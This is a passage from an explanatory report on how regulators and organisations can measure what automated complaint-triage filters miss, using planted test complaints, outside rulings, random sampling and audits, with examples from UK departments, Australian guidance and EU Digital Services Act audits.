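An organisation could weaken a bypass by giving the complaints that skip the filter to its best staff, telling staff which complaints these are, or placing the bypass after a chatbot that has already turned most people away. The random selection also has to happen outside the filter. Strydom similarly argues that an AI intake tool shouldn't control which cases go to a person.

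### Planting complaints with known answers

Testers can send in invented complaints, as the Dutch researchers did with mystery callers. If the agency plants 100 serious complaints and its filter flags 90, it has within days an estimate as precise as the bypass would give in 25 months. Testers can also send pairs of complaints that differ in one fact, such as an eviction date, to see whether that fact changes the filter's decision.

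The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, recommends "known outcome" tests led by the officials responsible for the policy. This is a sensible way to find programming errors, but officials who misunderstand the law will write the wrong answers into the tests. For example, a Robodebt official who believed that averaging income was lawful would have counted an averaged debt as correct. The guide also suggests that outside groups contribute scenarios designed to test a system's limits, which could catch such mistakes.

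The main weakness of planted complaints is that they may be too easy for the filter, as the physicians' messages were in the Medicaid study. Testers can make them more realistic by adapting old complaints that a tribunal later upheld and keeping their spelling mistakes and missing details.

Test complaints also need invented accounts with believable histories, or the filter may close them because it can't match them to a case. A few managers should know about the test so that nobody sends an ambulance to an invented person.

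An organisation can easily pass a test it wrote itself, especially if it also used the test to adjust the tool, as DWP did with its letter scanner. A regulator could prevent this by keeping its test complaints secret and replacing them after each test.

### Comparing outside rulings with the filter's labels

When a tribunal, ombudsman or dispute body overturns a decision, the organisation can look up how its filter handled the original complaint. This takes very little work, and it relies on an outside body's judgement rather than the organisation's own. If the organisation lost 40 cases last year and its filter had labelled 30 of them low priority, it can study those 30 misses and may find a common cause.

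But those 30 cases can't give the agency a miss rate, because the few people who take a rejected complaint further aren't typical.

The comparison also depends on records that may not exist. HateAid found that some platforms give users no reference number, which makes it harder to connect a later ruling with the original complaint. Some platforms also restricted the underlying content or account data too early, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide recommends logs that users can't alter and, where needed, the ability to run earlier versions of a system's rules. An agency with both could see how its filter had scored a complaint years earlier.

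An organisation can keep this figure low by settling strong cases before anyone rules on them, as the Australian government did when a Robodebt case reached the Federal Court.

### People who never filed a complaint

Reading closed complaints reveals nothing about people whose complaints never arrived. CPAG reported in 2023 that DWP freezes a person's online journal when it refuses their Universal Credit claim or ends their award. The person can no longer post an objection there, so DWP could read every journal message and not find an objection from them.

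A bypass has the same gap, and so do most outside rulings. Planted complaints can partly close it if testers start where a real person would. A tester with a frozen journal or a banned account would discover within minutes that the usual route was closed. But these tests would still miss people who don't complain because they feel ashamed, run out of phone credit or assume that the agency must be right.

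To find people who didn't complain, an agency has to sample its decisions instead of its complaints. It could pick 500 stopped payments at random, check each against fresh evidence and phone the people affected. This would show how many of them wrongly lost money and didn't object.

### What records and audits reveal

British government departments publish standard records of some of the algorithmic tools they use, but even a detailed record can leave out what a tool misses. FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* describes how Britain's foreign ministry sorts about 30,540 emails a month, most of which are probably not complaints. One of its AI tools, built on GPT-4.1, decides whether an email needs a reply. The ministry reports that the tool was 90 percent accurate in testing, but doesn't report its sensitivity, the share of emails needing a reply that it correctly identified. If nine in ten test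 emails needed a reply, a tool that marked every email as needing one would also have been 90 percent accurate.

Test results can also overstate a tool's accuracy. The record lists an email classifier as 73 percent accurate, then gives the "old model" an accuracy of about 34 percent. If these are the same model, a later check found less than half the accuracy first reported. The replacement scores about 60 percent.

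Microsoft's content filter is another possible source of misses. According to the record, it can block an email as offensive or too sensitive, and the ministry then classifies the email as offensive. A plea from someone whose brother is being tortured abroad could presumably get that label. The ministry says staff review all emails after sorting, so they can correct the mistake, but it would do real harm in a system where the label closed the case.

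DWP's record for its urgent-message tool gives a sensitivity of 79.7 percent. But the figures that DWP monitors on a dashboard, and that would prompt it to retrain the tool, are accuracy and precision. Both would probably improve if the tool flagged only the most obvious messages and missed more of the others.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has a safer design for handling complaints that lack necessary data. Its *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation* describes a tool that turns incoming complaints into cases and sends each one to a queue. The tool passes complaints with missing data to staff, so the regulator can count these failures. It can't count the complaints that the tool accepted but sent to the wrong queue.

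Ombudsmen ask for more than these records contain, but much of their guidance is optional, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman's checklist. The checklist also suggests monitoring automated systems through complaints data, which works poorly when the system being monitored decides which complaints staff see. According to an ombudsman's report described in iTnews' *More than 275 AI and automated decision tools in NSW public sector*, some New South Wales agencies wrongly assume that a system doesn't count as automated decision-making if a person is involved at some point. An agency that assumed this about a complaint filter might never check it.

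No regulator or auditor appears to have published a miss rate for a complaint filter in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing is the yearly audit that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms, which covers their complaint systems. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, compared the 2025 reports on 23 services. The auditors' negative opinions on complaint handling were mostly about delay. In its summary of those opinions, KPMG doesn't mention anyone measuring how many well-founded complaints a platform had rejected. It also found that auditors did not consistently disclose how they had tested.

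Platforms did best on Article 20(6), the rule against deciding complaints by software alone, with positive opinions in 90 percent of the audits. But HateAid suspects that TikTok and X use large-scale automation without labeling it. The auditors and HateAid could both be right if the auditors read the rule as Griffin and Stallman do.

### Who should run the checks

An organisation's own staff have the files and can phone the people who complained, but their employer may not want them to find many mistakes. Auditors have a weaker version of the same problem when the organisation they audit chooses and pays them, as platforms do in the EU.

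In the 2025 audit report that X published, the auditor gave a positive opinion on whether users had access to an effective complaint system. The auditor based this on making inquiries, inspecting the forms and confirming that complaining was free, electronic and possible for at least six months. These steps do not establish that a valid complaint succeeds. Elsewhere the report defines "diligent, objective, and proportionate" enforcement as enforcement in line with X's own policies. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) had already drawn attention to benchmarks that platforms set for themselves.

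X changed auditors after its first one, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG found that in the next round X got no negative opinion on any individual obligation, though its overall opinion was negative because of the European Commission's investigations. X may have improved, but auditors also have a reason to be lenient if a platform can replace them for being critical.

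Campaigners are more independent but have much less access. From 2020 to 2022, the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used freedom of information requests to learn how the Home Office picks marriages to investigate as possible shams. One reply took nearly eight months. Legal Action Group, a legal publisher, reports that the charity learned the Home Office's tool used eight criteria, most of them redacted, and then in 2023 that it used six. Nobody told the charity when or why the criteria had changed.

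A regulator or ombudsman is best placed to choose the sample, keep the test complaints secret and have its own reviewers decide the cases without seeing the filter's result. The organisation would supply the files and pay for the work. The NSW Ombudsman can already investigate complaints about badly designed automated systems, but people complain only about problems they notice. Routine sampling would find wrongly discarded complaints that nobody had noticed, though few ombudsman offices have spare staff to do it.

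### When it is simpler to read everything

For a small organisation, all this checking is often harder than having people read the complaints. Dorset Council, for example, receives 2,400 complaints a year. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 400 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year.

If the council used the filter from the example instead, the filter would flag about 280 complaints and close about 2,120, including five serious ones. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, staff would have to read about 950 closed complaints, or 45 percent of them. They would typically find only two of the five. Reading the 950 and the flagged complaints would take about 205 hours, so the filter would save roughly five weeks of one person's time a year, not counting the cost of the software.

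Sampling saves a large organisation much more reading, because the sample it needs barely grows with the number of complaints. If misses were as common among two million closed complaints as among the agency's 8,840, reading about 1,300 would give the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

However, large organisations sometimes read everything too. DWP's staff review every journal message and can flag urgent ones themselves, so DWP can count the urgent messages the tool misses without a separate sample, provided staff read the unflagged messages as carefully as the flagged ones.
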